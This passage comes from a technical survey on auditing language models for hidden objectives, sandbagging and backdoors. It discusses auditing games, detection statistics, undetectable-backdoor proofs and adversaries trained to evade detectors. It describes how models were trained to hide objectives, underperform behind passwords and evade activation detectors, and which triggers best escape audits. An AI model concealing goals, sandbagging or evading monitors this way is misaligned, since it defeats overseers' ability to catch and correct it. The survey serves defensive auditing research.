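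$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The auditor then accepts the first $k$ hypotheses. If the tests are independent, on average at most a share $q$ of the accepted hypotheses will be false. Suppose five of ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the other five give p-values above 0.2. With $q$ at 5%, the first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the auditor accepts four hypotheses. With Bonferroni's correction, the auditor would accept two.

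Either method works only if the auditor counts everything they tried, including abandoned prompts and settings. Automated investigators make this harder to judge. For example, an AuditBench run may count as successful even if nine out of ten guesses are wrong.

### The 52-bias audit

In a blind audit, the investigators don't know whether or how the model was modified. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so, and four teams then investigated it.

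All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read replies, did not. This fits the idea that access matters, but only one team lacked it, so its failure could also have been bad luck. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, since the successful teams had both.

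Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. A human team can play only once because it then knows the answer. A single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

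In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version built on Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained it on documents describing the biases, then on pairs of replies that exploited the biases to different degrees, and finally trained it to conceal the objective. The model also exploited five biases that they had left out of the reply pairs, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

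Before the final stage, when a user asked the model why it had also written a percentage as odds, its answer cited a bias in the reward models used to train it. After the final stage, its answer was only that the format was helpful. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the automated questioner had been given the secret.

Two black-box tricks that had worked on the original model also failed on the replica, where each revealed something about the biases in close to 0% of samples. On the original, having the model write the user's side of a conversation had worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a text about "the assistant" had worked in 11.4%. An auditor therefore can't assume a trick will work on one model because it worked on another, even if both have learned the same secret.

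The replica's activations were more informative. One feature of a standard sparse autoencoder was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or told users to vote. However, the researchers found this feature using prompts from the model's own training data, and in the original Llama it also responded to chemistry and technology. They did not run a blind game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have understood the feature. Kocher and colleagues report that Diff Mining later found tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

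AuditBench shows how a team could have useful evidence and still fail. One of its models cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming in this model, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another tool steered models towards honesty, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. That tool lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

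### The sandbagging audit

The 52-bias teams knew they had a suspicious model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task by including harmless models. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on a test, and three decoys. A blue team had to tell them apart.

The red team trained both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Cedar imitated it on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password made of unused tokens. Oak imitated it only on hacking exercises, and changing the indentation in the list of tools from four spaces to two restored its full ability.

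For the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, send prompts and use probes on the activations. For the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The last two columns give the team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
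| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises, overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three decoys and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Training access let it correct its verdicts on Cedar and Maple, but it then dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. It ended with two correct verdicts out of five, still slightly below the average from coin tosses.

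Training helped because a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full ability on a task. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train Oak on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that this training would probably have corrected both verdicts.

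The deception probes pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but they also reacted to the decoys' double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. This is a warning for auditors who rely on style, because double negatives are purely stylistic and appeared in one guilty model and one innocent one.

The rules probably made the task harder than many real audits. The blue team was allowed to compare the models with Llama 3.1 8B but not to try to identify the larger models they came from, so it could not do model diffing against the right reference. Taylor and colleagues note that one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate error rates.

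In January 2026, Anthropic reported a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues). A researcher had two hours to examine five models, three of which sabotaged the work they did for Anthropic. He classified all five correctly, estimating the probability of sabotage at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the two harmless models.

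The difference probably arose mainly because nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide. They sometimes deleted data or stated their intentions outright. Even so, the automated part of the audit flagged only one of them, because it averaged scores over about 2,100 transcripts, which hid the clearest examples. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

### An auditor that also sees the training data

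A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has the customers' training data, so it can give an auditor more information than outsiders usually get. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a Claude Sonnet 4 agent the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. The agent investigated each fine-tuning job and scored its risk from 0 to 10.

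They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, with 20 audits of each. Every example in the attack datasets was designed to look harmless by itself. For instance, one dataset taught the model a cipher so that the attacker could later ask for dangerous information in code.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
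| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus a harmful-request test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools, including data summaries and code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Chat access alone was almost useless, because the models misbehaved only when the auditor used the right cipher, phrase or instructions. The auditor could find these in the data. In one audit, the agent read three examples, learned the cipher and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The fine-tuned model answered in the same cipher, while the original model didn't understand the question.

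The best tool in AuditBench helped in a similar way, by producing varied texts that suggested what to ask. In both experiments, the most useful access gave the investigator a good hypothesis to test. Extra tools that didn't provide a hypothesis could make results worse. For example, the agent with the training data scored slightly lower when it also questioned the models.

The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm. The five harmless jobs produced 100 audits, so a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm. Had Egler and colleagues raised the cut-off to avoid that one too, detection would have fallen to 6.2%. Combining ten audits into a single verdict seems more reliable. With only the training data and questions, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. But five harmless datasets are far too few to represent a company's customers.

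At face value, the full agent's flag has a likelihood ratio of 56, meaning it is 56 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless job. If 1% of fine-tuning jobs were attacks, about 36% of its flags would be right. A pass is much weaker evidence. It is only 2.3 times as likely for a harmless job as for an attack, so the company would be wrong to treat a pass as proof that a job is harmless.

Some of the false alarms also had a real basis. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Whether flagging it is a mistake depends on whether the auditor is looking for malicious customers or unsafe models. These two aims need separate controls and error rates.

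### Are model organisms too easy?

All these tests use model organisms, which are models trained to have a planted behaviour. If narrow training makes that behaviour too easy to find, the detection rates will overstate how well the detector would work on real cases. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which found clear traces after narrow training but weak or no traces after broad chat training.

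The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Training on fewer examples weakened the traces, but it also weakened the model's belief in the planted facts. Suppressing the training subject's concepts during fine-tuning had only a limited effect.

AuditBench's results also vary widely with how its models were trained. Averaged over all tools, investigators found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs when a model had learned it from documents and was then trained to answer evasively. The figure was 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and whose later training also penalised confessions. On those models, nine of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Half of the example conversations were unrelated to the behaviour, which may have made these models harder to audit,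 but the training format also differed.

In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed three standards for a realistic organism:

- It shows the planted behaviour when it should, and not when the researchers remove the trigger.
- It keeps the original model's general knowledge, specialist knowledge and quality of conversation.
- Its reasoning and activations look natural. A classifier should do no better than chance at telling its reasoning on school maths problems from the original model's, and its activation differences should not reveal the training subject.

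Many existing model organisms fall short on natural reasoning. In 80 released models with a hidden decision rule, the score for it was 46.7% of the original model's. Retraining them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, significantly improved the score. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer DPO to supervised fine-tuning.

They also recommend blending the finished organism with its original. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $W_{\text{tgt}}$ for the fine-tuned ones, the blend is

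$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{tgt}}$$

In an organism that recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at full strength and fell below the required level only at $q = 0.6$ or less. Blending also restored most of the medical knowledge that the training had damaged.

Wang and colleagues disagree with the earlier advice about mixing in other data. Adding an equal amount of chat data made the organism's reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, because the model picked up the style of the added text. After training on one such mixture, 11.1% of the organism's reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. A style-based detector could flag this organism for its bullet lists without detecting the planted bias.

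The two recommendations are compatible. The earlier researchers mixed in web text to remove a strong trace in the activations. The medical organisms had almost no such trace, so adding chat data could only do harm. A researcher can measure the trace first and mix in data only if there is one to remove, choosing text close to the original model's style.

Wang and colleagues' results also complicate the objection that organisms are too easy to detect. In 19 organisms with harmless quirks, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Among the medical organisms, those with a racial bias revealed more when they had kept more medical knowledge, but those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational quality. These are correlations, and they differ in direction, so an auditor can't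 correct for unrealistic organisms by lowering every published detection rate. It is safer to test a detector on organisms made in several ways and report each detection rate separately.

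## What an adversary who knows the test can hide

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on models that nobody had trained to evade them. An adaptive adversary knows the detection method and trains the model to evade it. Mathematical proofs establish limits on what any auditor could find against such an adversary, and a few researchers have also tried to defeat their own detectors.

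### When the auditor never asks the right question

Suppose two models behave identically except on a small set of prompts, and each prompt the auditor draws has a probability $e$ of falling in that set. As with rare behaviours, the chance that $n$ independent queries all miss is $(1-e)^n$, so the chance that at least one hits the set is

$$1-(1-e)^n \le ne$$

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If $e$ is one in a million and the auditor sends 10,000 queries, $ne$ is 1%. In at least 99% of cases, then, the replies contain no difference for a classifier or measure of style to detect.

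Choosing each query based on earlier replies may not help either. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that if the set of triggering prompts is effectively random, each new prompt still has probability $e$ of being in it, so the limit of $ne$ holds. Many real backdoors are less random because they also respond to partial or inexact triggers. The full limit applies only if the adversary leaves no such hints.

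The limit matters most when a trigger is rare in testing but common after release. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test on a few snowy roads and then sell to someone who lives with snow. Let $\delta$ be the share of real prompts that contain the trigger, and $L$ the extra harm per triggered reply on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who has to allow for both a safe model and one with the trigger can't guarantee an average error in estimating the harm below

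$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-e)^n$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, $L = 1$ and the same 10,000 queries, this is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

### When every reply differs slightly

An adversary could instead spread a small change over all replies. The squared Hellinger distance measures how little two distributions overlap:

$$H^2(P,Q) = 1 - \sum_i \sqrt{P_i Q_i}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Over $n$ independent replies the overlaps multiply, giving $(1-H^2)^n$.

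Suppose the auditor considers both models equally likely at the start. The best possible test picks whichever model makes the observed replies more probable, so its error is half the sum, over all possible sets of replies, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, which gives the upper limit below. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the lower one:

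$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-H^2)^{2n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1-H^2)^n$$

When $H^2$ is small, both limits shrink exponentially with $nH^2$, so the number of replies the auditor needs to reach a fixed error is roughly proportional to $1/H^2$. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives this number as $\ln(1/\text{error})/H^2$, up to a constant factor.

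In the dessert example, where fine-tuning raised "cake" from 20% to 33%, $H^2$ is about 0.0116. The limits imply that the auditor needs somewhere between 69 and 197 sampled answers for a 5% error. If an adversary halves the distance $H$, the auditor needs four times as many.

The same rule applies to the rare trigger. If the auditor draws prompts at random, the overall $H^2$ is the $H^2$ between the two models' replies, averaged over all prompts. When the models differ completely on a share $e$ of prompts and match on the rest, that average is $e$.

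| Hidden change | Prompts affected | $H^2$ on those prompts | Average $H^2$ | Queries for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight shift in every reply | All | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 69 to 197 |
| Strong habit on one subject | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | About 1,600 to 4,600 |
| Complete change after a trigger | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.000001 | About 800,000 to 2.3 million |

These figures assume that the auditor knows both distributions exactly. A real auditor doesn't, and will need more queries.

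They also assume that a model is equally likely to be clean or backdoored before testing, and Pensia and colleagues show that this assumption can matter. One triggered reply proves the change if a clean model would never write it, but the absence of such replies is strong evidence only after many queries. Suppose a trigger appears in 1 of every 1,000 test prompts and an auditor wants at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong verdict. To pass a model that has given no triggered reply, the auditor needs about 2,300 queries if 1% of models have the backdoor and about 6,900 if 99% do.

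### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An auditor with access to the weights avoids some of these limits, because they no longer have to wait for a triggered reply. But in some models, a backdoor can't be detected even from the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval program. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the program approves it.

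Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier $h$, a program that sorts inputs into two classes. The dishonest one produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key, and anyone with the key can reverse $\tilde h$'s answer to any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ that lacks the key gives nearly the same results on both classifiers:

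$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the designer increases the security setting.

The paper's two main results differ in what the auditor may see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, since an auditor with the weights can also run every test available to an auditor without them.

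| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sees | Answers to chosen inputs | Weights, architecture and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a problem called sparse PCA, are hard |
| After seeing one altered input | An outsider still can't make another | An outsider can alter any input |

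A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and it is enough to build digital signatures. In the black-box construction, the model in effect checks whether an input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even by studying its weights. But someone who studies the weights might notice the checking mechanism, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

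In the white-box construction, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the backdoor would then require solving a problem that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, to be intractable. Modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions. The company's client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, but this works only if the client can specify the whole training procedure in advance.

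Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the white-box construction based on lattice problems, someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as effectively as someone with it. Their own backdoor gives its owner a provable advantage and works in deep networks. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling the backdoored network from an honest one.

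This result requires the first layer to be a fixed random compression of the input, later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models learn their first layer, so the proof doesn't cover them. The backdoor is also unusual in that it makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

### From classifiers to language models

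*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box idea to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two programs of the same size that do the same thing. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. Even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled circuits, so the proof compares one scrambled model with another. An auditor who found such a circuit in an ordinary chat model would have good reason to be suspicious, whether or not it hid a backdoor.

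In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, they claim that the hidden behaviour can't be elicited. This differs from undetectability, because an auditor might recognise that a mechanism is there without being able to trigger it.

These constructions all require an adversary who controls the weights or the random numbers. Secret fine-tuning usually works through the training data, where the theory is more favourable to auditors. Kaneko considers an adversary who can only supply labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising the trigger, an auditor with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The adversary therefore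 cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn this way.

Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with the proof. In two tests, the trigger was a property of a list of 16 numbers. When it depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's copies with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both had about 50% accuracy on new triggers, which is chance, although the backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples. A third test used writing style as the trigger, and the two scored 79% and 80%.

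But an auditor who suspects an unknown backdoor has no labelled triggers to learn from. Kaneko partly addresses this with an existing search tool that uses the model's weights to propose likely triggers. For triggers made of one or two fixed strings, the proposals worked as well as true labels. With three to eight strings, the auditor needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The tool also started with the hidden reply it was trying to produce, which real auditors often don't have. So the proof removes the cryptographic obstacle to reconstructing a planted trigger, but the auditor still has to find the first examples.

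### Adversaries that researchers have tried

Haselhorst and colleagues made the most direct attempt to defeat their own detector, which works by training a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations. Their adversary knew the method but not which ordinary prompts the auditor would use. They retrained the Voldemort-quoting model to also hide the signal that the detector measures.

When the adversary didn't try to suppress the signal, the backdoor responded to every trigger, and the test prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups. When the adversary did try, the backdoor responded to between 13% and 48% of triggers, depending on the setting, and sometimes fired when it shouldn't have. The researchers conclude that the adversary can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor's behaviour.

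Haselhorst and colleagues' results support a weaker claim, that hiding the signal made this backdoor less reliable. In two of the six attempts the Harry Potter group fell outside the top 5%, once while the backdoor still responded to nearly half of its triggers, often enough that it could still do harm. They call the analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

However, hiding a backdoor doesn't always weaken it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that a language model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors kept the backdoor fully working, while all the existing detectors in the comparison did worse. How much hiding weakens a backdoor therefore depends on the detector. The detectors in this experiment look for unusual inputs to a single model, so the result doesn't refute activation matching.

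Parekh tested CANARY, a method for detecting harmful training data from filtered activation differences, against three adversaries. The first rewrote the harmful medical advice in a harmless-sounding clinical style, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000 for every share of harmful data tested. This is good evidence that CANARY doesn't depend on crude wording, but the advice was still harmful, so the adversary hadn't removed the main thing CANARY is meant to measure.

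The second adversary added noise to the training updates, which lowered the AUROC to between 0.953 and 0.980. That is still high, but short of the full robustness that the paper's abstract claims. The third adversary partly succeeded, lowering the AUROC to between 0.815 and 0.862. Parekh calls this strategy self-defeating because it should also limit how much harm the adversary can plant, but doesn't report how harmful the resulting models were. All three tests used only the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and none used the 1% share of harmful data that the paper's main claim is based on.

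The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues uses ordinary prompts so that a provider would struggle to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. In the experiments, however, the provider sent a fixed share of queries to the altered model without trying to recognise the test. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method against someone who fully understands it. Even if the prompts look ordinary, a provider can often avoid detection by altering very few replies. If it alters one reply in 1,000, a test with 100 queries has less than a 10% chance of receiving an altered reply. With a 5% false-positive rate, no such test can detect this provider more than about 15% of the time.

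These adversaries were mild by the standards of computer security. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key and will keep trying until something works. Haselhorst and colleagues came closest to this standard, because their adversary worked directly against the measured signal, but they tried only six variations. None of Parekh's adversaries trained against the CANARY score itself. Surviving these tests is better than having faced no adversary, but it is weak evidence of how the detectors would do against a well-funded developer.

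The proofs have the opposite weakness, because they concern the best possible adversary. They establish that certain undetectable backdoors exist in certain kinds of model, but they give no reason to think that a particular chat model contains one, or that anyone could plant one by ordinary fine-tuning. For an auditor, they imply that no test can certify every model as clean. The experiments are a better guide to the chance of catching a typical offender, provided that the offender is no more determined than the adversaries in them.

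### What is costly to hide and what is cheap

A broad disposition is hard to hide because it shows in the model's ordinary behaviour. If a company wants its model to recommend its products to millions of users, an auditor can see those recommendations too, and making them rarer or weaker reduces the benefit to the company. Under the definition used by Goldwasser and colleagues, a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from an honest one only if the inputs on which it misbehaves are vanishingly rare in ordinary data. An adversary using their constructions can therefore hide a trigger but not a habit that shows in everyday replies.

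An adversary can remove the incidental traces of training, such as a teacher's favourite phrases or unusually short replies, without giving up anything of value. These traces are useful for catching someone careless, but their absence is weak evidence that nothing was hidden. This especially limits stylometry, because much of what it measures is incidental. An auditor who expects a determined adversary should rely more on what the model recommends, conceals or gets wrong.

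A rare trigger barely changes a model's ordinary behaviour, so it is easy to hide from someone who only reads the replies, though not necessarily from an auditor with full access. But it works only when somebody supplies the trigger, so a secret password suits an attacker who plans to use the model personally and is of little use for influencing the public.

An adversary can reach many users with little effort by choosing a trigger that ordinary users supply without knowing it. A date after the model's release, a company's name or a sign that the model is working on real files may be missing from every test prompt and present in most real ones. But an auditor can guess such triggers, unlike a random password, and can look for them by replaying real conversations, changing the apparent date and employer, and continuing to sample the model's replies after release.
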